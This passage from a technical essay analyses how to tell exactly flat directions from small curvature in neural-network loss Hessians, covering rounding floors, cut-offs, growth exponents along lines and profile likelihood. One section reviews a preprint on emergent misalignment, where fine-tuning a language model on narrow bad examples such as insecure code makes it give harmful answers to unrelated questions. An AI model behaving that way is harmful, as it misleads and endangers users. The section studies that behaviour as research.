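LOBPCG, the method Huang and colleagues use for large networks, converges to the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues by adjusting a block of perpendicular vectors v to minimise the curvature vᵀHv/vᵀv. With a block of 64, a step of their procedure takes about a minute on the vision transformer. But they measured the transformer's outputs on 512 images with 1,000 outputs each, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank at most 512,000 and at least 21 million null directions. The 64 vectors are a tiny sample of those, and they don't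 show how many there are or which eigenvalues lie just above zero.

### Rounding and missing data

Single precision has a relative precision of about 1.2·10⁻⁷ and double precision about 2.2·10⁻¹⁶. An error matrix added to H shifts each eigenvalue by at most the error matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue, and rounding errors grow in proportion to H. The floor below which a computed eigenvalue means nothing is therefore roughly

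(relative precision) × (largest eigenvalue),

often times a factor that grows with the size of the matrix. The ten-coefficient polynomial from the previous section has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.75 and a smallest of about 10⁻¹³. The floor is 2·10⁻⁷ in single precision and 4·10⁻¹⁶ in double, so only double precision shows that the minimum is regular.

Rounding error in a computed eigenvalue scales with the largest eigenvalue as well as with machine precision. Granziol ran ten Lanczos steps on a model with 70 billion parameters and found nearly all the weight at one Ritz value, 0.0145 on one dataset and 1.1·10⁻⁶ on another. He notes that the second value is about ten times machine precision (1.2·10⁻⁷) and leaves open whether it is zero. But this comparison leaves out the largest Ritz values, which were around 8·10⁴ in magnitude. The rounding error could therefore be as large as 10⁻², so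 neither value is clear evidence of a nonzero eigenvalue.

The spectrum can show where the numerical noise floor lies. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), a study of networks that physicists fit to data on the proton's constituents, plots the eigenvalues and singular values of JJᵀ, where J stacks the derivatives of all outputs. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ. Since none of them can be negative, the two curves should coincide, and they separate where numerical noise sets in.

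Computing the singular values of J directly is better than diagonalising JᵀJ if J fits in memory. The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so a relative floor of 10⁻⁷ on the singular values corresponds to a floor of 10⁻¹⁴ on the eigenvalues.

Using only part of the data causes a different error. Suppose one example in 10,000 contributes a curvature of 1 along some direction and the others contribute nothing. The true curvature is 10⁻⁴, but a random subset of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of including none of the contributing examples, and the computed curvature is then exactly zero at any numerical precision.

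A training set that is small relative to the number of parameters can also force most eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix to be exactly zero. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) attributes the concentration of eigenvalues at zero in a 28-million-parameter network to the use of only 50,000 training examples. With ten classes, the rank bound from the section on exact flat directions allows at most 450,000 positive eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix, so more than 98% of its eigenvalues are zero.

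### Curvature away from the minimum

The loss

L = (x² + y² − 1)²

has its minima on the unit circle and doesn't change under rotation. At a point (x, 0), the symmetry direction is the y-direction, and the curvature along it is

∂²L/∂y² = 4(x² − 1).

The curvature is zero at x = 1, 0.08 at x = 1.01 and −0.08 at x = 0.99. The value 0.08 is the exact curvature at a point where training has not finished, so higher numerical precision or more data would not bring it to zero.

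The spurious curvature is ±4√L, so it can be large even when the loss is small. At x = 1.01, the loss is only 0.0004 but the spurious curvature is about ±0.08. Training would have to reduce the loss to about 6·10⁻¹⁸ to bring the curvature's magnitude below 10⁻⁸.

As in the two-weight network earlier, the Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the exact zero. Treat x² + y² as the network's output and 1 as the target. The output's derivatives at (x, 0) are (2x, 0), so the Gauss-Newton matrix is

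[[8x², 0], [0, 0]],

with a zero along y whether or not x equals 1. The behavioural loss gives the same answer. If training stops at x = 1.01, it is (x² + y² − 1.0201)², which is zero on the circle through the stopping point, so its Hessian there has no residual part. As Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, show, the behavioural Hessian on the training set equals the Gauss-Newton part of the training loss's Hessian under squared error, with matching constants.

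Huang and colleagues computed the Hessians of the training loss and the behavioural loss in double precision for four of their recurrent networks. Gradient norms at the end of training were between 0.002 and 0.01. The training loss Hessian had several hundred negative eigenvalues, and the behavioural loss Hessian had none. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) reports a similar contrast in 16 networks trained on handwritten digits. The smallest Hessian eigenvalues and the number of negative ones varied a lot between networks, while the eigenvalues of a matrix that equals the Hessian in expectation and can't have negative eigenvalues were stable.

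The residual part of the Hessian can also reflect real curvature in the training loss. When the two merged tanh units fit the data imperfectly, all the positive curvature along the direction that separates them comes from the residual part, so the Gauss-Newton matrix misses it. The behavioural loss is therefore suited to finding parameter changes that preserve the network's function, but finding those that preserve its fit to the data requires the training loss.

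For classifiers, the result also depends on what counts as the output. Matveev and colleagues compare the inputs to the softmax. Adding a constant to all of these inputs leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the behavioural loss, so the softmax shifts are no longer null directions. Confident predictions also no longer shrink the curvature, because the factor p(1 − p) is absent.

### Choosing a cut-off

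Zero eigenvalues are easiest to identify when the spectrum has a gap, with one group of eigenvalues at the rounding floor and all the others far above it. Singh and colleagues found such a gap in linear networks, where the computed ranks matched their formulas exactly for different widths, depths and sample sizes. With tanh units, they found many tiny eigenvalues above machine precision and no clear gap.

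A theoretical count can replace a gap in the spectrum only if it is a count of exact zeros. A network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, 10 outputs and no biases has 2,720 weights. If the network is linear, fits the data exactly and has inputs of full rank, its Hessian has rank 640. For the ReLU version, Singh and colleagues found in experiments that the Gauss-Newton rank is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, here 2,670. A cut-off chosen to give rank 640 in the ReLU network could label up to 2,030 small-curvature directions as zero.

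They still recommend the linear count as a "numerical rank", and it works well for approximating the matrix. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of the same sizes, keeping as many eigenvectors as the linear formula gives for the full Hessian left an error of 0.002%. The other eigenvalues are therefore small, but not necessarily zero.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, bounds the rank by a constant times the number of classes times the number of units. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 million parameters, the bound implies that at least 96.4% of the eigenvalues are zero. The weight that Lanczos assigned to the Ritz value nearest zero mostly agreed. But the derivation leaves out the ReLUs, and that weight also includes small positive eigenvalues, so the agreement doesn't establish that the zeros are exact.

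Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, claim instead that in practice the Hessian almost certainly has full rank. That is fair for a matrix full of rounding errors, but wrong for the exact Hessian of a network with inputs that never vary, such as the border pixels that are black in every handwritten-digit image they trained on.

The most common rule is to call an eigenvalue zero if it is below a fixed fraction of the largest one. The study of proton data uses 10⁻⁷, just above the noise in single precision, and Matveev and colleagues use 10⁻⁶. For the recurrent network with 4,611 parameters, Huang and colleagues counted the eigenvalues of the behavioural Hessian below different cut-offs. The counts are medians over five trained networks.

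| Cut-off as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues below it |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,896 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,145 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 |

They found no gap between sharp and flat directions, so the number of eigenvalues counted as zero depends mostly on the cut-off. The architecture guarantees only 64 exact zeros, because the network adds two bias vectors of length 64 to the same sum, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Its tanh units have no rescaling symmetry, so they add no others. The other 1,637 directions below the strictest cut-off may be null or have small curvature. Single precision could not settle this, because its floor for this network is about 1.3·10⁻⁶, above the cut-off of 1.1·10⁻⁶.

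A relative cut-off also depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose we add a third parameter with curvature 10⁻⁵ to the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 4. The third parameter's eigenvalue is 2.5·10⁻⁶ times as large, so it counts as nonzero under a relative cut-off of 10⁻⁶. At a = 10, b = 1/10, the network computes the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is about 200, so the third parameter's eigenvalue counts as zero.

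A better way to choose the threshold for zero is to start from the loss increase one can tolerate. If a displacement has length at most t and the loss may rise by at most ε, directions whose Hessian eigenvalue h is below 2ε/t² are flat enough, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. Counting them gives a definite number, but the count does not separate exact flat directions, higher-order flat directions and directions of small curvature.

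### The behavioural recovery rank

Matveev and colleagues count the directions a network needs to perform well, instead of counting zero eigenvalues. They compute the eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian at the trained weights w* and order them by eigenvalue. They then start from reference weights, either all zeros or the initial weights, and add the part of the displacement from there to w* that lies along the first k eigenvectors. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k at which the loss or accuracy meets a chosen tolerance.

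They tested it on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to copy a teacher network of the same kind with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. The students had 3 to 20 hidden units, and each added unit brought 21 more parameters. At moderate tolerances, the recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added unit up to the teacher's width, and by 1.7 beyond it. When they estimated from the data the width at which growth slows, they got 9.5 units, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

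So most of the parameters in the extra units hardly matter for matching the teacher approximately. This is weak evidence about which eigenvalues are exactly zero, because the rank kept growing with width at tight tolerances. Matveev and colleagues attribute that growth to many directions of small but nonzero curvature, which start to matter at those tolerances.

On handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units, the recovery rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, although test accuracy only varied between 95.3% and 97.1%. They took this as a sign that the wider networks use additional directions. The evidence is weaker than in the teacher experiment because they trained only one network per width and computed only 12,000 eigenvectors. With that many eigenvectors, they could only use accuracy thresholds up to 92%, about what a linear classifier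 achieves. All 12,000 eigenvalues were above 10⁻⁶ times the largest, so the experiment did not reach eigenvalues small enough to raise the question of whether they are zero.

The recovery rank can also exceed the Hessian's rank. Take the two-weight network again, with trained weights a = 2, b = 1/2 and reference weights zero. The only direction with positive curvature is (1/2, 2). Restoring only the part of the displacement along it gives a ≈ 0.24 and b ≈ 0.94, so the output is 0.22 instead of 1. The rest of the displacement lies along the null direction, but removing it changes the output because the weights move in a straight line while the flat set is a hyperbola. With a = b = 1, one direction suffices. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery rank depends on such rescalings, and that the projected weights can lie far from the trained ones, where the quadratic approximation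 fails.

### Changing precision, data and training time

A single spectrum can't show why an eigenvalue is tiny, but when the measurement changes, the eigenvalue changes differently depending on the cause. Tracking the eigenvector as well helps, because eigenvalues can change order.

| Cause of the computed value | Double instead of single precision | More data | Longer training | Gauss-Newton matrix |
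|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding error on a true zero | shrinks by a factor of up to 5·10⁸ | no trend | no trend | similar error |
| Symmetry direction away from the minimum | stays | no trend | shrinks with the gradient | zero |
| Too few examples | stays zero | becomes positive | stays zero | zero until new examples arrive |
| Quartic direction, exact fit still in progress | stays | settles | shrinks as 1/(training time) | two-thirds of the Hessian's value |
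| Small positive curvature, exact fit | settles once above the floor | settles | settles | same value |

The entries for the quartic direction follow from the slow approach to a quartic minimum calculated earlier. If the loss along the valley is κt⁴, with t the distance and τ the number of steps times the learning rate, then t² ≈ 1/(8κτ) after long training, and the eigenvalue is

12κt² ≈ 1.5/τ,

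whatever the value of κ. For a sixth-power direction the result is 1.25/τ. At an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁵ after τ = 150,000, doubling the training time should therefore halve it, while a quadratic minimum with h = 10⁻⁵ would keep its curvature. The Gauss-Newton share is smaller because the outputs change as t², which gives 8κt² from the first derivatives and leaves 4κt² to the residual part.

Two effects complicate the training-time test. Weight decay leaves the rescaling directions with the curvature 2β derived in the previous section, however long training lasts. Without weight decay, a classifier's growing confidence can shrink even its ordinary eigenvalues. Using the behavioural loss on the softmax inputs removes the weight-decay curvature from the rescaling directions and the confidence factor from the ordinary eigenvalues.

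Granziol's experiments include a partial version of the data test. On a model with 12 billion parameters, negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used more of the model's training text, which suggests they came from sampling error. On Wikipedia text, large negative eigenvalues remained with more data, as one would expect if the model is not at a minimum for that text. The test therefore has to use the training distribution.

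Known symmetries can be used to measure rounding error. A ReLU network with 256 active hidden units must have at least 256 zero eigenvalues in its Gauss-Newton matrix, and the recurrent network above must have 64, so any nonzero values computed for these directions are rounding error. Another eigenvalue that is no larger cannot be called positive at that precision. One that stays well above them in double precision and settles as data and training time increase most likely reflects a small positive curvature.

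## Measuring how fast the loss grows along a line

An eigenvalue at the rounding floor leaves open whether the loss rises a little further out. Evaluating the loss at a series of steps along the eigenvector gives some of that information. Take a unit vector v and compute the excess loss

E(t) = L(w* + t·v) − L(w*)

for steps t that cover several powers of ten, always on the same examples. If E(t) ≈ c·t^p, then

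log E(t) ≈ log c + p·log t,

so a plot of log E against log t is a straight line whose slope is the growth exponent p. Doubling t should multiply E by 4 along a quadratic direction and by 16 along a quartic one, which is a quick check on the fitted slope.

If training stopped before the minimum, E also contains a term linear in t. If the gradient component along v is 10⁻⁴ and the quartic term is t⁴, the linear term is larger up to t ≈ 0.05. Averaging E(t) and E(−t) removes the linear term but leaves the spurious curvature caused by unfinished training. The behavioural loss has neither problem, because its minimum is exactly at the trained weights.

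The behavioural loss can have a larger or smaller exponent than the training loss. Suppose a network has one weight w, its two outputs are cos w and sin w, and both targets are 0. The squared error is 1 for every w, so the training loss is exactly flat, but the outputs change with w and the behavioural loss grows as t². Bushnaq and colleagues point out that keeping the function the same is a stricter requirement than keeping the training loss the same, so the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss is at least as large as that of the training loss.

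The choice of v matters more than the fit. *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows that the expected curvature along a random direction is proportional to the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. In one of its examples, a saddle with 100 more positive than negative eigenvalues often looked like a minimum in random slices. Similarly, a random line through a minimum with 400 null directions and 60 positive eigenvalues gives an exponent of 2, because the line almost certainly has a component along the 60 directions of positive curvature, so v has to lie in the null space to test the null directions.

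The measurement also needs directions with known exponents as controls. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue should give 2. In a network with smooth activations, merged units like the two tanh units discussed earlier provide a direction with exponent 4. Copy a hidden unit, give each copy half of the outgoing weights, and move the copies' incoming weights by +t·u and −t·u for some vector u. If the unit has activation σ, inputs x and total input z, half the sum of the two copies' outputs is

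½σ(z + t·u·x) + ½σ(z − t·u·x) = σ(z) + ½t²·(u·x)²·σ″(z) + …

The network's outputs change only at second order in t along the planted direction, so the behavioural loss grows as t⁴. Copying the unit leaves the function unchanged, so this control runs on the trained network itself. Tilting the planted direction by a small angle φ towards the top eigenvector, which has eigenvalue h₁, gives it a curvature of h₁·sin²φ. Varying φ then shows the smallest curvature the measurement can detect.

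### Small curvature can look quartic

Suppose the excess loss along a line is

E(t) = ½h·t² + c·t⁴,

with a small positive curvature h. The two terms are equal at t = √(h/2c), where E = h²/(2c). The slope of the log-log plot is close to 2 well below this step, exactly 3 at it, and close to 4 well above it. It climbs from 2.1 to 3.9 while t grows by a factor of 19. A fit to five steps centred on the crossover, each twice the last, gives a slope of 3, which is not the exponent of either term. The doubling check reveals the problem, because the ratios rise from 4.7 to 13.6 across the five steps.

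For h = 10⁻⁶ and c = 1, the crossover is at t ≈ 7×10⁻⁴, where the excess loss is about 5×10⁻¹³. If the training loss is about 1, single precision can't resolve changes much below 10⁻⁷, so the smallest usable step is about 0.02. At that step, the quadratic term is less than 0.2% of the excess loss and the measured slope is 3.997, so the direction looks quartic even though it has a quadratic minimum.

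In general, if the resolution is s, the crossover is visible only when h²/(2c) is larger than s, that is, when

h > √(2cs).

The behavioural loss has a much finer resolution because it subtracts the outputs before squaring. If the outputs are of order 1 and have rounding errors of 10⁻⁷, the errors contribute about 10⁻¹⁴ to the mean squared difference, which is below the crossover at 5×10⁻¹³. The table gives the smallest h that each measurement can distinguish from zero when c = 1.

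| Measurement | Resolution s | Smallest detectable h |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss near 1, single precision | 1.2×10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| Behavioural loss, outputs near 1, single precision | 1.4×10⁻¹⁴ | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Training loss near 1, double precision | 2.2×10⁻¹⁶ | 2×10⁻⁸ |
| Behavioural loss, outputs near 1, double precision | 5×10⁻³² | 3×10⁻¹⁶ |

These are best cases, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. If they make the outputs ten times less accurate, the smallest detectable h for the behavioural loss becomes ten times larger.

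The last row is no better than computing the curvature vᵀHv directly in double precision, where the rounding error is about 2×10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue. The line test is therefore useful because it also measures the higher-order terms, which we need to predict how much a step of a given size will raise the loss, and not because it finds smaller curvatures.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, doesn't automatically have the same advantage as the mean squared difference. It sums the terms p·log(p/q), where p and q are the original and new probabilities. Some terms are positive and others negative, and they nearly cancel, so errors of 10⁻⁷ in the logarithms can leave an error of about the same size in the sum.

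One could also estimate curvature from three loss values, as (E(t) + E(−t))/t². At t = 10⁻³ and a loss near 1, single-precision rounding errors can change this estimate by about 0.2, which is 200,000 times the curvature in the example. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) excluded finite-difference Hessians because half their curvatures were spuriously negative, and used exact Hessian-vector products instead. Rounding error is a plausible cause, since pure noise would make about half the estimates negative.

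### Earlier measurements along lines

Researchers compared the loss with its quadratic approximation long before they tried to measure growth exponents this way. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained a convolutional ReLU network with 3.3 million parameters on handwritten digits. They plotted the true loss and the quadratic approximation along Hessian eigenvectors, setting each step to a multiplier times the gradient's component along that eigenvector. Along the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue, the approximation was acceptable over the whole range. Along the one with the most negative eigenvalue, it failed once the multiplier exceeded about 0.05.

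They also fitted a quadratic to the true loss over a wider range along each eigenvector. The fitted curvature was larger than the Hessian's, and the difference was greatest for negative eigenvalues. A positive quartic term would cause this, since fitting a quadratic to ½ht² + ct⁴ over steps from −T to T gives a curvature of h + (12/7)·cT².

This experiment couldn't show what the near-zero eigenvalues mean. Alain and colleagues computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, and they note that their plots leave out more than 99.99% of the spectrum. Their curves come from the 50th training step, which they chose arbitrarily because the pattern was similar throughout training. The network was not at a minimum then, so there was no growth exponent to measure.

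Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, trained three image classifiers by gradient descent until the loss stopped decreasing or nearly did. They then plotted the loss along the direction of the gradient and found that it grew more slowly than a quadratic. They stress that this is consistent with the Taylor expansion, which holds only very close to the minimum. Over a wider range, along both the gradient and a random direction, they found a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one.

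If a loss grows more slowly than quadratically at larger steps, its log-log plot has a slope below 2 there. The same slowing can give a quartic minimum a slope of about 2 at larger steps. For example, t⁴/(t² + 10⁻⁴) has a slope of 2.02 at t = 0.1 and 3.98 at t = 0.001. The steps therefore have to reach close to the noise floor, even if the first few already give a clean slope. Ma and colleagues observed slower-than-quadratic growth along the gradient, which near the end of training probably points mostly along directions of large curvature, so their result provides little evidence about the null space.

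Matveev and colleagues restored only part of a network's learned displacement and compared the behavioural loss with its quadratic prediction. Once they had restored most of the leading directions, leaving out only low-curvature ones, the prediction was too low in their wider student networks. Quartic terms would explain this, but so would exactly flat sets that curve away from the straight line.

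### Exponents in a 14-billion-parameter language model

Nadaf (2026), in the preprint *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured growth exponents in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If the original model's loss were flat along the weight directions involved, this could explain why fine-tuning changes the model so easily.

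Nadaf extracted eight directions from the weight changes in three published fine-tuned versions of the model. The loss was the average KL divergence between the original model's next-token predictions and those of the perturbed model, on 64 sequences of 512 tokens. This loss has its minimum, zero, at the original weights, so it has no linear term there. Nadaf evaluated it at steps of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 along each direction and fitted a slope to the points where the loss was above 10⁻⁸. If fewer than three points were left, the program reported the direction as unreadable.

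The median exponent was 2.001 over the eight directions and 2.002 over a matched set of random directions, and a permutation test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Doubling the step multiplied the loss by 4, to within 5%, in all eight directions. When Nadaf perturbed the model's activations instead of its weights, the exponents were between 1.999 and 2.001.

The fit returned 2.00 and 4.00 for planted curves with exponents 2 and 4. Nadaf computed these curves without the model, by feeding exact powers of the step size to the fitting procedure, although another appendix describes planted controls in general as signals inserted into the real model. The test shows that the procedure can return 4, but not that it would have found a quartic direction in Qwen. A copied hidden unit, as described above, would also have tested the perturbation and the loss evaluation.

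In Appendix D.3 of the preprint, Nadaf defines the exponent β by KL ≈ c·ε^β, where ε is the step size, and gives three reasons for measuring β instead of the curvature. Curvature vanishes along a degenerate direction, so measuring it there gives only noise. A direction with small curvature also isn't necessarily degenerate. And rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the function, whereas Nadaf says that β, the order of the zero, is invariant under reparameterization.

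That last claim is true of an exponent of 2 but not of larger exponents measured along straight lines. For example, the loss (y − x²)² grows as the fourth power along the x-axis, but if we replace y by z = y − x², the loss becomes z², which is constant along the new x-axis. A smooth change of variables can bend straight lines, and this can change the exponent measured along them unless it is 2. Nadaf's measured exponents were all 2, so the problem does not affect them.

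The result covers only the directions Nadaf tested. Almost any direction in weight space has some component with positive curvature, as the random directions confirm, so we should expect an exponent of 2 unless the direction lies almost exactly in the null space. Finding an exponent of 2 along all eight directions doesn't even rule out a flat direction in the space they span. For the loss (x + y)², both coordinate axes have an exponent of 2, but the loss is exactly flat along (1, −1). The 8×8 matrix of second derivatives within that space would show whether such a direction exists, and it takes only eight Hessian-vector products to compute.

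Nadaf tried to measure the volume of the low-loss region within the eight-dimensional space. The estimated learning coefficient was 0.0006, whereas a regular minimum would give 4. Nadaf attributes the low estimate to the sampler, which kept the parameters too close to the starting point to measure any volume, and concludes only that a degeneracy beyond the reach of the measurement is "not excluded, only unmeasured".

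### Flat sets that bend away from the line

Take the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² at a = b = 1, where the null direction is (1, −1). A unit step t along it gives a = 1 + t/√2 and b = 1 − t/√2. Their product is 1 − t²/2, so the loss is

(t²/2)² = t⁴/4.

The slope is 4 at every scale, with no crossover and no sign of rounding error. Yet the direction is exactly flat, and λ = 1/2 with no quartic contribution. The measured loss is nonzero only because the straight line leaves the hyperbola ab = 1, where the loss is zero. At t = 1 the line is at a ≈ 1.71 and b ≈ 0.29, where the loss is 1/4. Changing b to about 0.59 while keeping a fixed would bring the loss back to zero.

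The same happens with every rescaling symmetry of a ReLU network. A straight step along a unit's generator multiplies its incoming weights and bias by 1 + s and its outgoing weights by 1 − s, so the unit's contribution to the next layer is multiplied by 1 − s². The outputs change in proportion to s², and the behavioural loss in proportion to s⁴. In the CIFAR-10 network with 256 hidden units, all 256 rescaling directions would look quartic as long as their units are active. Counting 1/4 for each would add 64 to the learning coefficient, but their correct contribution is zero.

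Other exact symmetries give a constant loss along the line, because their flat sets are straight. In a two-layer linear network, a straight step along the generator for a matrix X turns W₁ into (I + sX)W₁ and W₂ into W₂(I − sX). The product of the two is

W₂(I − s²X²)W₁,

which stays constant when X² = 0. This is the case when X has a single nonzero entry off the diagonal.

| Exactly flat direction | What happens along the straight line | Measured slope |
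|---|---|---|
| Softmax shift | function constant | none |
| Outgoing weight moved between identical units | function constant | none |
| Incoming weights scaled before batch normalization | function constant | none |
| Rescaling of an active ReLU unit | contribution times 1 − s² | 4 |
| Linear layers, X with one off-diagonal entry | function constant | none |
| Linear layers, X a rotation of two units | contributions of both units times 1 + s² | 4 |

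So the slope depends on how the flat set bends, and a slope of 4 can come from either a bent flat set or a merged pair of tanh units. Telling them apart requires letting the other parameters readjust at each step, which the next section covers.

Volume estimates that use straight lines have the same weakness, because they count only the part of the low-loss region that straight lines from the minimum can reach. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a method that measures how far one can go from a minimum along random straight lines before the loss exceeds a threshold, which underestimates the true volume. The paper still defends the method on the grounds that it is robust and needs little compute, and points out that the true volume may be infinite.

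### Mixtures of null vectors

As with x²y² in the first section, any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the null space is a valid set of eigenvectors. Matveev and colleagues make a similar point about leading eigenvectors, whose span is unique only if there is a gap between the last of their eigenvalues and the next one. The null vectors that a numerical routine returns depend on its starting point and rounding errors.

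The two-tanh network shows what this does to the line test. Take the exact fit with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1. One null direction shifts output weight from one unit to the other and is exactly flat, and the other moves the two input weights apart and is quartic. A routine will return two mixtures of them,

cos φ · (shift) + sin φ · (separation),

with an arbitrary angle φ for the first and φ + 90° for the second. A step t along such a vector changes the output on input x by

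t²·sin φ·(cos φ·x·tanh′(x) + ½·sin φ·x²·tanh″(x)) + …

The first term in the bracket appears because the two units no longer have equal output weights when their input weights separate. The loss grows as t⁴ unless φ is exactly 0° or 180°. On the inputs x = 1, 2, 3, the t⁴ coefficient is 0.061 at φ = 90°, 0.0014 at φ = 10° and 0.00002 at φ = 1°. The loss will therefore almost always appear to grow as t⁴ along both returned vectors, although it is exactly constant along a straight line in one of the two null directions.

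Flat directions are even easier to miss in a larger null space. Suppose the null space has 1,000 dimensions, and the loss is c·y⁴ for one coordinate y and constant in the other 999. A typical returned vector has a squared overlap of about 1/1000 with the y-direction, so the loss along it is about 10⁻⁶·c·t⁴. With enough precision, nearly all 1,000 vectors would give a slope of 4, and the count of flat directions would be close to zero.

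One could look for flat lines by searching the null space for vectors with the smallest fourth-order coefficient. In the two-tanh network, this search can get stuck near φ = 43°, where the coefficient has a second local minimum of about 0.0025. It would also miss curved flat sets, because their fourth-order coefficient along a straight line isn't zero.

Mixing also affects directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero. If rounding errors in the Hessian are around 10⁻⁵, the routine can't distinguish an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ from zero, and it may return vectors that mix the two corresponding directions. Each mixture has positive curvature, so a sufficiently precise line test gives a slope of 2 for all of them, even though only one of the underlying directions is curved.

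A small component along a leading eigenvector has the same effect. If a computed null vector v is off by an angle of 10⁻⁴ towards a direction with eigenvalue 100, its curvature is 100·(10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁶, which is the value of h in the crossover example. If the quartic coefficient were 1, this error in v would bend the plot from a slope of 4 to a slope of 2 below t ≈ 7×10⁻⁴.

This is harder still for the CIFAR-10 network of Kühn and Rosenow, because they computed only the 5,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Subtracting a random vector's components along those 5,000 would leave a mixture of all 405,880 other directions. Its slope would show whether the mixture has curvature, but not how many of the directions do.

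### Kinks in ReLU networks

Along a line in weight space, the output of a ReLU network on a fixed example is a polynomial in the position t until some unit's input changes sign. The polynomial then changes, which can change the slope of the log-log plot.

Consider again the two merged ReLU units whose kinks move apart to −t and t, which give a slope of 3 on inputs spread evenly around zero. Now take 1,000 inputs on an interval of length 1, spaced 0.001 apart, with the two nearest to zero at ±0.0005. For t below 0.0005 the kinks have not reached any input, and the loss does not change at all. Just above that, only the two nearest inputs contribute, and the loss is proportional to (t − 0.0005)². The slope of the log-log plot is then

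2t/(t − 0.0005),

which is 12 at t = 0.0006, 4 at t = 0.001 and 3 at t = 0.0015. By t = 0.01 the slope has settled at about 3.01. A short range of steps around t = 0.001 would suggest a quartic direction, although the training loss is exactly flat for small steps and the loss on the full distribution grows as the third power.

Inactive units cause the same pattern. If a unit needs a bias change of t₀ before any training example activates it, the loss is typically constant up to t₀ and then grows as (t − t₀)². The log-log slope of this increase is 4 at t = 2t₀ and falls towards 2 as t increases. Changing the bias the other way keeps the unit inactive, so E(t) and E(−t) differ once t exceeds t₀, and averaging them would hide this.

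A forward pass already computes the inputs of all units, so at each step it takes little extra computation to count the units whose input has changed sign on at least one example since t = 0. If the count is zero throughout the fitted range, kinks on those examples can't have influenced the slope.

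## Following a valley that curves

A straight step along the null direction of (ab − 1)² leaves the hyperbola of minima, so the loss grows as t⁴/4 although the direction is exactly flat. Letting the other parameters readjust after each step corrects this. Fix the displacement t along a unit vector v, minimise the loss over all displacements u perpendicular to v, and record

P(t) = min over u of L(w* + t·v + u) − L(w*).

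This function is the profile of the loss along v. For (ab − 1)² at a = b = 1, with v = (1, −1)/√2, a further displacement s along (1, 1)/√2 gives

ab = (1 + s/√2)² − t²/2,

which equals 1 when s = √2·(√(1 + t²/2) − 1). At t = 1 this means s ≈ 0.32, a ≈ 1.93 and b ≈ 0.52, and the loss is back at zero. Such an s exists for every t, so the profile is zero everywhere. In the other two losses in the table, x already has its best value and readjustment changes nothing.

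| Loss | Direction | Loss along the straight line | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² at a = b = 1 | (1, −1)/√2 | t⁴/4 | 0 |
| x² + y⁴ at the origin | y-axis | t⁴ | t⁴ |
| x² + δy² at the origin | y-axis | δt² | δt² |

The resolution limits from the previous section still apply, so if δt² stays below the smallest detectable loss difference at every step, the third profile looks like the first.

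### The profile likelihood

Biologists have used this test for years. In *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009) applied it to models of chemical reactions in cells, using the profile likelihood, a statistical concept they credit to earlier work. To compute their loss, χ², they divide each difference between model and data by its measurement error and sum the squares. They fix one parameter at a time instead of a general direction, refit all the others, and distinguish two ways data can fail to determine a parameter.

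A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if the other parameters can fully compensate for any change in it. Its profile is flat, and more precise data of the same kind will not make it identifiable. An example is a valley along θ₁·θ₂ = 10, a hyperbola like that of the two-weight network. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if its profile has a unique minimum but never rises above a threshold on at least one side, so its confidence interval is infinite. For a 95% interval on a single parameter, the threshold is 3.84 above the minimum χ².

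Structural non-identifiability corresponds to exact flatness, but practical non-identifiability does not correspond to small curvature. The profiles δt² and t⁴ both eventually cross any threshold, however small δ is, so by this definition their parameters are identifiable, with wide intervals. A parameter is practically non-identifiable when the loss levels off below the threshold, as δy²/(1 + y²) can, since it never exceeds δ. If δ = 10⁻⁴ in units of the noise variance, n data points can raise χ² by at most n·10⁻⁴, which passes the threshold of 3.84 only when n exceeds 38,400. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* uses the term more loosely, for any parameter with a shallow profile, and acknowledges that shallowness is a matter of degree, which leaves the choice of threshold to the researcher.

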